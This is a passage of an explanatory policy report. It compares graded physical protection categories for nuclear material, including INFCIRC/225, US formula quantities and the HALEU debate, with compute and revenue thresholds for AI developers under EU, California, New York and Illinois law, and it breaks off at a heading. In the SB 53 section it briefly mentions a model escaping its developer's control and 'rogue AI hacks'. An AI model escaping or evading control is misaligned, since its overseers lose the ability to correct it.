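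Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225 introduced the idea in 1999. Revision 5 permits a threat assessment, a simpler alternative that describes the motivations, intentions and capabilities of possible adversaries without specifying the exact attributes that the protection must withstand. A threat assessment takes fewer resources and suits material of low sensitivity.

Because each government defines its own adversary, the IAEA does not have to rewrite its recommendations whenever the threat changes. Revision 5 was the first version after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the draft did not contain the words "terrorism" or "terrorist". The Australian paper attributes this to the design basis threat, which could already include such attackers. NTI argues that advances in cyberattacks, drones and artificial intelligence have changed the threat in ways that few people foresaw when the IAEA issued Revision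 5, and cites a 2019 cyberattack on India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant. Governments can already include drones in their design basis threats, so NTI's complaint is mainly that the recommendations do not prompt slower governments to do so.

Another weakness is that the category table is public and uniform, but each government chooses the adversary that its sites must withstand and keeps the details secret. Two stores that each hold 3 kilograms of plutonium are both in Category I and can both comply with the recommendations, even if one could resist a far stronger attack than the other. Outsiders are unlikely to notice the difference, because the IAEA reviews physical protection only when a government invites it.

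### Mixed holdings and the US formula

The international table has a separate row for each material and no rule for a store that holds several. The IAEA's 2018 implementing guide, *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, devotes an appendix to adding them up. The United States has a rule of its own, based on the "formula quantity". A holding is Category I if this sum comes to 5,000 grams or more:

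grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if it is in HEU. The factor of 2.5 is the ratio between the Category I thresholds in the table, which are 5 kilograms for uranium-235 and 2 kilograms for each of the other two materials. The formula therefore adds up the fraction of each material's threshold that the holding contains.

If a site holds 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in HEU and 900 grams of plutonium, each material is Category II by itself, but together they are Category I. Plutonium is weighted by 2.5, so the total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250 grams, which is above the 5,000-gram threshold. Equivalently, the uranium is 60 percent of its Category I threshold and the plutonium is 45 percent of its own, which adds up to 105 percent.

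Without a rule for adding up different materials, a site could keep 4.9 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, 1.9 kilograms of uranium-233 and 1.9 kilograms of plutonium under Category II protection. Together these come to 14,400 grams under the formula, nearly three times the Category I threshold.

The NRC has similar sums for the lower categories, with different factors because the lines have different ratios.

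| Line | Factor for uranium-233 and plutonium | Sum needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 2.5 | 5,000 g or more | 3,000 g uranium-235 and 900 g plutonium: 5,250 g |
| Category II | 2 | More than 1,000 g | 600 g uranium-235 and 300 g plutonium: 1,200 g |
| Category III | 1 | More than 15 g | 10 g uranium-235 and 6 g plutonium: 16 g |

If the NRC used 2.5 at the Category II line as well, plutonium would cross it at 400 grams instead of 500.

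American regulations usually describe Category I as "a formula quantity of strategic special nuclear material", Category II as material "of moderate strategic significance" and Category III as material "of low strategic significance". "Special nuclear material" is the American legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Adding "strategic" before it limits the enriched uranium to HEU.

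Under that restriction, uranium enriched to just below 20 percent never counts toward the Category I sum. A site with 4.9 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU would remain in Category II even if it also held half a tonne of uranium at 19 percent, which contains another 95 kilograms of uranium-235. The formula also does not depend on whether the material is pure metal or a dilute mixture, which the US Department of Energy grades separately through its attractiveness levels. It is easy to apply, though, because it requires only the weights and enrichments that a licensee already records for its accounts.

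### From a booklet to a treaty

A panel of experts wrote the IAEA's first recommendations on physical protection in 1972, at the request of the agency's director general. The IAEA published a revised text in 1975 as INFCIRC/225 and has revised it five times since. Its page *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists revisions in 1977, 1989, 1993, 1999 and 2011.

Revision 1 (1977) already had a table of categories, which governments adopted when they negotiated the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980. The provision for lowering the category of highly radioactive fuel also dates from Revision 1.

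Since then the treaty and the recommendations have influenced each other. The IAEA began the 1993 revision partly to bring INFCIRC/225 into line with the Convention. The 1999 revision separated protection against theft from protection against sabotage more clearly, and experts drew on it to write a list of physical protection objectives and twelve "fundamental principles", one of which is the graded approach. The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the objectives and principles in September 2001, and the 2005 Amendment to the Convention included the principles. In October 2007 the IAEA brought together 20 experts from 14 states to begin work on Revision 5, partly to align the recommendations with the Amendment.

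The Convention is short and mostly specifies which material governments have to protect. Few governments could design a security system from it alone. INFCIRC/225 explains how to protect the material.

### What binds and what only recommends

The 2005 Amendment extended the Convention to domestic nuclear material through the fundamental principles, which parties apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. It did not extend the detailed list in Annex I to domestic stores and laboratories. A party to the amended Convention therefore has a binding duty to grade its protection at home, but much more freedom in deciding what each grade involves.

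The IAEA's 2018 guide states that its security guidance, which includes INFCIRC/225, "is not binding on States", but that the word "should" in the guidance indicates an international consensus that states need to take the recommended measures or equivalent ones. Ignoring Revision 5 would not in itself break a treaty, but a government that did so would have difficulty explaining how it met its duties under the Convention.

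Trade agreements can make the recommendations compulsory. All of Australia's bilateral uranium supply agreements require each party to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material, and the United States and Canada have agreements with similar terms. Some agreements also allow the supplier to check compliance. The Australian paper describes a US-India reprocessing arrangement under which American visitors may look at the perimeter and access points of listed plants and visit their central alarm stations.

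US export law likewise requires countries that receive American nuclear exports to provide protection "at least comparable" to INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (FindLaw reproduces the rule). The rule cites the edition by number and date, so the NRC would have to amend it before a later edition applied. Other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear trade, also use INFCIRC/225 to judge whether protection is effective, and many states refer to it in their own laws.

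This dependence is why INFCIRC/225 still contains so much practical detail. The IAEA now publishes its security guidance as a hierarchy, with brief principles at the top and practical detail in lower-level guides, where much of the detail in INFCIRC/225 would fit better. Revision 5 kept it because countries that had written the document into supply agreements needed one complete standard to refer to.

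The thresholds in the category table are also harder to change than the SQs, which are in no treaty. The IAEA could put new thresholds into the next revision of INFCIRC/225, but the old ones would remain in the Convention until its parties amended it. The last amendment took 11 years to come into force because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it.

### Revision 6

Revision 5 is still the current edition. The IAEA plans to replace it, but slowly. A review that began in 2019 brought together more than 100 participants from over 60 states, and in late 2020 the committee of governments that oversees the IAEA's security guidance recommended a "limited revision". The IAEA's project plan, the *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), sets this timetable:

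| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Drafting | January 2025 to February 2027 |
| Comments from member states | July to October 2027 |
| Committee approval of the final draft | June 2028 |
| Publication | Second quarter of 2029 |

The revision was still being drafted in 2025, according to the *Chair's report* (2025) from the committee's 27th meeting, which the industry body WNTI summarised. Lackner, a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, notes in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (2025) that the IAEA has been issuing guidance of this kind for more than 50 years. If the revision keeps to its schedule, Revision 5 will have been current for 18 years, longer than any earlier version.

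Nothing in the plan suggests that the category amounts will change. The topics it lists are unclear definitions, computer security, insiders, new technologies and the ability to keep protection going during a pandemic or natural disaster. The drafters are to keep the document's structure, mostly limit their changes to individual sentences and paragraphs, and remember how much states value stability. That caution is reasonable because so many laws and contracts cite the document, but anyone who thinks the amounts are wrong will probably have to wait until the 2030s for a chance to change them.

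NTI also notes that Revision 5 has no explicit guidance on reducing or eliminating HEU, although more than 20 countries have pledged not to use it in new civilian facilities and to convert or close existing HEU reactors as soon as feasible. Two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since removed all their HEU. The table does give operators some reason to stop using HEU. A research reactor that replaced fresh HEU fuel containing 6 kilograms of uranium-235 with fuel containing the same amount at 19.75 percent enrichment would move from Category I to Category III and spend much less on guards.

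### American rules in 2026

The United States is changing its rules faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and, in particular, to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules. The commission published its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), on 26 June 2026 and took comments until 27 July. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules have for too long "reflected the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC 2026).

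The proposal would replace many detailed instructions with performance standards. Licensees would have to show that their protection can detect, assess, interdict and neutralise a threat, but would have more choice in how to do so. At power reactors, for example, the NRC would drop the fixed minimum of ten armed responders and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. It would also let some sites rely on the police for armed response, though relying on outside forces alone would require the commission's approval. The NRC estimates that the full proposal would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry.

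Most of the NRC's proposal concerns sabotage of reactors, but some of it affects the protection of material against theft. The current rules require "high assurance" that licensees' use of material does not endanger national security or public safety. The NRC would change this to "reasonable assurance" in several places, including the section that governs formula quantities. It argues that the substance would not change, because the commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that security rules should not aim at "zero risk". If they are equivalent, the new wording would mainly affect how strictly inspectors and licensees interpret the requirement, which could still change what they accept as good enough.

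The proposal would also affect the row for irradiated fuel. Many American power stations keep old fuel in dry casks, sometimes on sites where the reactor has closed. Their operators could choose to follow rules written for such stores instead of those for working reactors, and would then no longer have to protect the casks against the design basis threat. The NRC reasons that sabotage would have much smaller consequences without a working reactor. This applies the graded approach to the assumed adversary as well as to physical barriers.

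In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that the plan would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorist attack, and that it was meant to save them money. The criticism mainly concerns attacks on reactors.

A separate NRC proposal would loosen the federal rules for Category III, the lowest category. Many American states, called Agreement States, license certain nuclear materials in place of the NRC, but their licensees must still follow the federal physical protection rule if they hold Category III material. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Material Changes* (2026) that the proposal would remove this requirement and leave oversight of that material to the states. The amounts that define Category III would stay the same, but the duties could then differ from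 state to state.

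## Do the category lines follow the danger?

The category lines follow the danger fairly well for pure material and poorly for much else. The table doesn't account for form or dilution, so plutonium counts the same whether it is a piece of metal or a few percent of a ceramic fuel. Some critics think operators therefore have to guard dilute material too heavily, while others think they may guard large stocks of reactor fuel too lightly.

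### Why Category I starts below one SQ

Category I starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity (SQ), and at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), a fifth of one. The drafters do not appear to have published a reason for either figure. In the 1989 edition of its recommendations, Revision 2 of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA expressed a general worry that stolen material could let "a technically competent group" build a nuclear explosive, but it did not explain the amounts in the table.

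The adversary here is a group of thieves, whereas the SQ assumes a government making its first weapon. That difference alone can't explain the lower figures, because a group less skilled than a government would probably need at least as much material.

A better explanation is that thieves may steal more than once, so a single theft is serious even if it yields only part of what they need. The closest thing to an official statement of this is a draft State Department cable, which James Shea, an NRC official, circulated to the commissioners in *Physical Security Assurances for U.S. Nuclear Exports* (1978). The cable described Category I as material "capable of making a significant contribution to a nuclear weapon", and a contribution can be less than a whole weapon. Four thefts of 2 kilograms of plutonium would add up to one SQ, as would five thefts of 5 kilograms of uranium-235. This explanation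 is an inference from one phrase in an American draft, and the international table may have been drawn up for other reasons.

*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) reports that NRC staff had the same worry about inspections. They feared that people would take a target quantity to mean that smaller thefts did not matter, and they considered repeated diversions of smaller amounts a real concern.

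The drafters probably did not calculate the lines from the SQs. Setting every line at a quarter of an SQ would have put the HEU line at 6.25 kilograms, so 2 kilograms for plutonium and 5 for HEU look like round numbers chosen for each material. The categories may also be older than the SQ as an inspection figure. *Should INFCIRC/225/Rev.3 Categorization of Nuclear Material Be Revised?*, an article about the 1993 edition, describes the guidance on categories as "largely unchanged" since the IAEA's first recommendations in 1972. The agency's advisers did not endorse the SQs until 1977.

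The Category I line soon affected American exports. By 1978 the United States would not export Category I material until an American team had visited the receiving country to review its security. For Categories II and III, it relied on written assurances and available information.

### A review that changed little

The 1989 recommendations state that a material's category should reflect its potential hazard, which depends on type, isotopic composition, physical and chemical form, degree of dilution, radiation level and quantity. However, the table that follows has no column or row for form or dilution.

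Some governments were already dissatisfied with the table. In a footnote to the preface, the IAEA recorded that "a number of Member States" wanted a review as soon as possible, and in any case before the 1992 review conference of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It did not name the states or explain their complaints.

The request changed very little. The current table, which the NRC reprints from Revision 5, keeps the 1989 Category I and II amounts for plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235. Category III now has a minimum amount, such as 15 grams for plutonium, whereas the 1989 table exempted only amounts too small to be a radiation hazard. Spent fuel from power reactors now also has its own row.

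The article about the 1993 edition called for a revision to deal better with material containing plutonium, but later editions kept the thresholds. The drafters may have been reluctant to change them because the same table is in the Convention, which is hard to amend.

The 1989 edition allowed one exception to the thresholds. If a government judged that somebody might credibly try to scatter plutonium to cause contamination, it could assign the plutonium to any category, regardless of quantity. The thresholds were meant for the risk of a nuclear explosive, and a much smaller amount could contaminate a place.

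### Pure metal and dilute mixtures

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear theft, illustrates the problem with a shipment from the Vinca research institute in Serbia. The example comes from *What Kind of Material Needs What Level of Security?*, an April 2014 Belfer Center blog post summarising a talk he gave. In August 2002 the United States helped fly 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent out of the country, and 1,200 armed troops guarded it on the way to the airport. The shipment contained about 38 kilograms of uranium-235, more than seven times the Category I threshold. Under US Department of Energy rules, the same material at one of the department's sites would have been in Category III and needed "hardly any security".

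This is probably because the department also considers how much work it would take to turn the stolen material into a weapon. It assigns each item an attractiveness level from A to E, then uses the level and the amount to place the item in one of four categories.

| Attractiveness level | Material | Where Category I starts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons, test devices and some partly assembled ones | Any amount |
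| B | Pure products, such as metal | 2 kg of plutonium |
| C | Other high-grade material | 6 kg of plutonium or 20 kg of uranium-235 |
| D | Low-grade material, more dilute or less pure | Never (Category II at most) |
| E | All other accountable material | Never (below Category III) |

The department's Category I line for pure plutonium matches the international one. Its line for plutonium in other high-grade forms is three times as high, and the department has no Category I line for low-grade material.

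Suppose a store holds 200 kilograms of fresh reactor fuel that is 5 percent plutonium by weight. The fuel contains 10 kilograms of plutonium, so the international table puts it in Category I, the same category as 10 kilograms of plutonium metal. But under the department's rules, a solid with less than 10 percent plutonium is at level D, so the fuel can be in Category II at most.

NRC staff proposed adding a simpler version of this idea to the rules for civil sites. Their "dilution factor" was the weight of the nuclear material divided by the total weight of everything that a thief could not easily separate from it by mechanical means. The version they published in January 2015, summarised in Horowitz (2025), *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, would have classed solids with 1 to 10 percent plutonium or uranium-233, or 1 to 20 percent uranium-235,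 as "moderately dilute" and required lighter protection for Category I amounts of them.

| | Category I | Moderately dilute Category I |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Prevent removal of the material | Detect an attempt at once and delay the thieves until local police can recover the material |
| Armed staff | At least ten tactical responders on site | Armed guards, with no minimum number |
| Insiders | Analysis of insider risks, and a rule that nobody works alone with the material | Vetting of people with access |

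The treatment for moderately dilute material was roughly what the staff proposed for Category II. Bunn (2014), in *Comment on Proposed Rule on Enhanced Security at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, strongly opposed an earlier version, in which the cut-off was 20 percent for all of these materials. He accepted that dilute material is less dangerous, because thieves would have to take more of it and would then need time to recover the nuclear material. But he argued that a group able to make a weapon from pure plutonium, which is the harder task, could probably recover the material too.

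He cited decades of official studies in support. A National Academy of Sciences panel had rated the chemical barrier on a scale from zero to four, giving a two to mixtures that needed chemical separation and a one to pure plutonium oxide. A 1970s NRC study had concluded that blending plutonium down "should not be used as a basis for reducing the level of safeguards protection".

Bunn also objected to the plan to chase thieves instead of stopping them at the site. Police caught the suspects in 48 to 82 percent of pursuits in the studies he cited, and nuclear thieves would probably be better armed than the usual suspect. The NRC has no authority over how well local police perform. He also feared that other countries, including some whose security was already too modest, would copy the American rule.

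Bunn preferred a smaller reduction, in which sites would still have to defend dilute material against a design basis threat, though perhaps a weaker one. He noted that the Department of Energy keeps this requirement for moderately dilute material. His objection to the size of the staff's cut is convincing, because the studies he cites show a modest difference in danger and the staff proposed a large difference in protection. But his argument does not justify the international table, which makes no allowance for dilution.

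The public could not fully test the staff's argument. According to Bunn, the staff relied on a classified study by an expert at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the public documents did not outline the study's reasoning.

Other work from Los Alamos has had a different purpose. Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2011), from Los Alamos and two other national laboratories, set out to compare the attractiveness of materials without revealing sensitive information, in order to reinforce graded approaches and prevent cuts in existing safeguards and security requirements. *The Application of materials attractiveness in a graded approach*, by specialists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), examines attractiveness and quantity together to find the minimum security strategy that would prevent an adversary from building a nuclear explosive. Attractiveness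 can therefore justify either more protection or less, depending on where the regulator starts. Outsiders can check kilograms more easily than an attractiveness grade that rests partly on secret work.

The NRC never turned the proposal into a rule. The question has returned because some American reactor developers may want to reprocess fuel on site, which would give them Category I amounts of material. The NRC has no settled rules for reprocessing. It stopped writing them in 2021 because companies seemed to have little interest, and its existing accounting rules for Category I sites exclude reprocessing plants.

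Horowitz, of Sandia National Laboratories, extends a January 2025 study of accounting at such plants to their physical security. He suggests that a plant could argue for using the rules for moderately dilute material if its product had less than 10 percent plutonium and less than 20 percent uranium-235 by weight. A site with both pure and dilute material could keep its own response force for the pure material and rely on outside forces for the dilute material, provided its barriers delayed thieves long enough. He warns that nobody has settled how to combine such rules with protection against sabotage, and advises companies to consult the NRC.

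In 2014 Bunn thought the proposal would bring few benefits, partly because he expected no commercial reprocessing in the United States for decades. That reason is weaker if companies apply for licences. His objection about security is unaffected, and it would matter more if there were more plants.

### The radiation discount

The international table puts fuel that gives off more than 1 gray per hour one category lower. This makes sense only if the radiation would stop thieves, either because they fear a harmful dose or because they fall ill before they finish.

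Bunn reports that careful time-and-motion studies found this level "would not be remotely enough" to stop thieves who did not care about their health. Horowitz cites a 2005 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated 100 grays per hour would disable a person in about 30 minutes. At the table's threshold, a thief would receive a hundredth of that dose in the same time.

The Department of Energy has dropped the fixed radiation threshold. A site that wants credit for radiation has to analyse what a thief would have to do and how long it would take, and then show that the radiation would probably disable the thief before the theft was complete. This is more work for the site, but it measures what protects the material, which is the dose a thief would receive during the theft.

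NRC staff proposed to keep a fixed number but raise it to 50 grays per hour, fifty times the international threshold. The proposal was also more generous than the international rule, because material above that level would have needed no protection against theft, though rules against sabotage could still apply. Used HEU fuel from a research reactor that has 6 kilograms of uranium-235 and gives off 2 grays per hour can be Category II under the international rule, but its radiation would not have lowered its category under the staff's proposal.

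The IAEA responded more mildly in Revision 5, keeping the 1 gray threshold and only urging caution where attackers might be willing to die. A government with good reason to expect only thieves who value their lives can therefore still rely on the threshold. But specialists had found that figure inadequate, and a government that does nothing can go on using it.

### Sharp edges

A store with 1,990 grams of plutonium is in Category II. Adding 10 grams would put it in Category I, which requires the strictest protection, though the danger would hardly change. This threshold can usefully encourage operators to keep less material, but it can also leave several sites just below it, each holding nearly 2 kilograms without Category I protection.

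Attractiveness levels spread the jumps over more lines but do not remove them. They also add new ones, such as the jump at the Department of Energy's line of 10 percent plutonium by weight. A solid just below that line can never be in Category I, however much of it a site holds, but a solid just above it can.

Regulators can use judgement to make the category lines less rigid. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Categorisation for Theft*, has separate sections on the form of the material and on adding up separate holdings. Such judgement makes categorisation somewhat less predictable, and operators planning a new building want to know in advance which rules will apply.

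### Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent

The most active dispute concerns high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), particularly uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent. Many small reactor designs need it. Under the rules in the NRC's *Security & Safeguards of New Fuels*, such material stays in Category II however much a site holds, so 10 tonnes is in the same category as 100 kilograms.

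In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists proposes protecting HALEU stocks that contain about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 much like Category I amounts of HEU. At 19.75 percent enrichment, this is about 101 kilograms of uranium. He notes that public reports from US national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible.

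His concern is partly about scale. When governments drew up the table, civil users had little need for large amounts of this material, but the new reactor projects need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. The World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)* describes a US government plan to make about 3.1 tonnes over two to four years by diluting surplus HEU. If its enrichment were 19.75 percent, that material would contain about 610 kilograms of uranium-235, some thirty times Lyman's proposed threshold.

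The dispute became public in June 2024, when R. Scott Kemp, Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel published an article in *Science* on the weapons potential of HALEU. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' summary, *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), they found that HALEU could be used directly in a weapon, contrary to a widely held assumption, and that the risks of terrorism and proliferation were therefore greater than the government and industry had acknowledged. They wanted a security review before HALEU became a standard fuel.

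The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, disagreed. Its *Open Letter to Science* said that members and officers of two of its divisions had reviewed the article and remained "unconvinced". The society objected to the United States setting international security policy alone by changing its domestic limits. In a press release, the society added that the article had suggested the result of its own review in advance, a limit of 10 to 12 percent enrichment for reactor fuel. The society also called the article's general claim about HALEU "imprudent and irrelevant", because the claim was based on unclassified formulas from the Manhattan Project era, and deferred to the NNSA on the matter.

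The society's complaint about a predetermined limit is a fair point about procedure, but a review could still reach that limit on the evidence. Its technical objection is hard for an outsider to weigh because the better evidence is classified. The *Science* paper therefore had to rely on public formulas, and the society's public reply left the question to the agency that holds the classified evidence.

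The NNSA took a middle position. Its administrator, Jill Hruby, responded to the article in a letter to *Science* that the NNSA (2025) reproduced. According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), Hruby announced that the NNSA was "finalizing plans" to commission the National Academies to study HALEU's proliferation risks. Hruby listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and form as important risk factors. The category table uses enrichment, but in this range it puts all quantities of 10 kilograms of uranium-235 or more in the same category, and it does not include form or reactor type.

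Forsberg and Kadak (2025), in *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels*, argue that fuel made of small coated particles in graphite significantly reduces proliferation risks compared with other fuels and reactor types. If they are right, a fair table might need a higher Category I line for that fuel than for uranium metal of the same enrichment, which would favour the industry. A single figure such as Lyman's 20 kilograms would ignore the material's form, as the present table does, but it would at least take account of the size of a stock.

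In November 2025 Lyman drew on a newly declassified document in his article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which summarised his conclusion as an urgent need for an international review of small reactors that use this fuel (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The document is the February 1978 NRC memorandum by Shea and Smith, with a State Department cable of October 1977 attached. The cable proposed goals for IAEA inspections and drew the line for "high fissile content" uranium at 10 percent instead of 20.

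The cable shows that the 20 percent line was open to debate while the IAEA was settling its inspection goals. It is much weaker evidence that uranium at 10 percent is dangerous. The State Department was willing to accept 20 percent, and it justified the lower figure by saying that the IAEA had practical problems making distinctions at 20. Shea and Smith reported that nobody had done a formal study to support the cable's criteria. NRC staff preferred 20 percent because it matched American domestic rules, and complained that the cable gave no good reason to depart from them.

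The cable also rejected an intermediate class for uranium between 10 and 20 percent. The protection table has such a class, but it goes no higher than Category II, however large the stock. Adding a Category I line for this class, as Lyman proposes, would keep the 20 percent boundary between HEU and low enriched uranium and change only the duties of sites with large stocks. For a reactor site with more than about 100 kilograms of fresh fuel at 19.75 percent, those duties could include keeping the armed force that Category I sites need. That would be expensive for a small reactor, and the NRC now prefers to add security measures to Category II sites case by case.

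## How are the duties of AI developers tiered today?

AI laws sort developers mainly by how much computing they used to train a model, while AI companies base their own safeguards on what a model can do in tests. As of December 2026, two laws with compute thresholds are in force: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no compute threshold, only a secret capability threshold in a voluntary scheme.

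AI laws are much less specific than the rules for nuclear material, which set out the protection that Category I material needs. A developer that trains a model above a compute threshold has to assess its models' dangers and explain how it manages them, but it largely decides for itself which abilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are enough.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk because it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the duties that follow. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Providers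 of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Both sets of duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The threshold is less rigid than the 2-kilogram threshold for Category I plutonium. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, for instance because the model has very many users.

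Developers can calculate training compute from their hardware:

compute = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of top speed achieved

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and averages 40 percent of that. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the model. For a language model of the usual design, a common approximation is 6 × the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) × the number of tokens (short pieces of text) processed in training. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 14.4 trillion tokens, this also gives about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If a company's two results differed widely, a regulator would have reason to ask questions, as a nuclear inspector does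 when the measured material doesn't match the records. Erben and colleagues suggest this cross-check, along with protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of large computing clusters, which could reveal undeclared training.

The result also depends on which computing counts. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final run of the main training phase, while the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning (extra training for particular skills) and generating artificial training data. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computing that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. They also propose that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training phase, well before the model exists.

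They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires updating it regularly. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a threshold that matches the largest models today would be a tenth of the compute of the largest models in about a year and a half. The Commission can change the European threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is far easier than amending the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material.

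The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. From 2 August 2026, the Act as adopted allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law's text, which the AGORA database reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides the duties as follows:

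- Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in each model report, and regularly send the Office a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

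A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties, although the same model would be well above the European threshold. A company with little revenue and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations has only the basic duties, and the clause on civil penalties does not apply to it because it covers only large frontier developers. Revenue measures what a company can afford, which the nuclear categories do not consider, so a laboratory with 2 kilograms of plutonium is in Category I whether it is rich or poor.

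The 10^26 figure includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer adds. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26, so it crosses the threshold. A small firm that lightly modifies another developer's large model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition requires the firm itself to have used, or to intend to use, that much computing.

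The law addresses model capabilities through the safety framework. In it, a large developer has to describe how it defines and tests for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds when a model has them. The definitions "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer chooses the tests, thresholds and safeguards.

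The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. That is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company in the upper tier. The law gives the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services no right to enter a company's premises or test its models, so they depend on what companies and their employees report.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts only if it results in death or physical injury. Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks the governor made a mistake by vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, and signing this narrower one. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended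 to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Legislators had narrowed SB 53 to meet objections. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Only the legislature can now change the figures. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

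California has since added a voluntary scheme for outside assessment of AI systems. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up independent organisations to do the assessments, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, but its amended version applies only from 2027. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, after complaining that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3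 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services gains broad powers to write rules and enforce the act. California gave no agency comparable power over its law.

Illinois adopted much the same definitions and thresholds on 6 July 2026 and added the strongest check in any of the three state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. An auditor hired by the developer is still less independent than an IAEA inspector, whom the inspected plant does not choose or pay. Many of the law's substantive duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

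### The federal government

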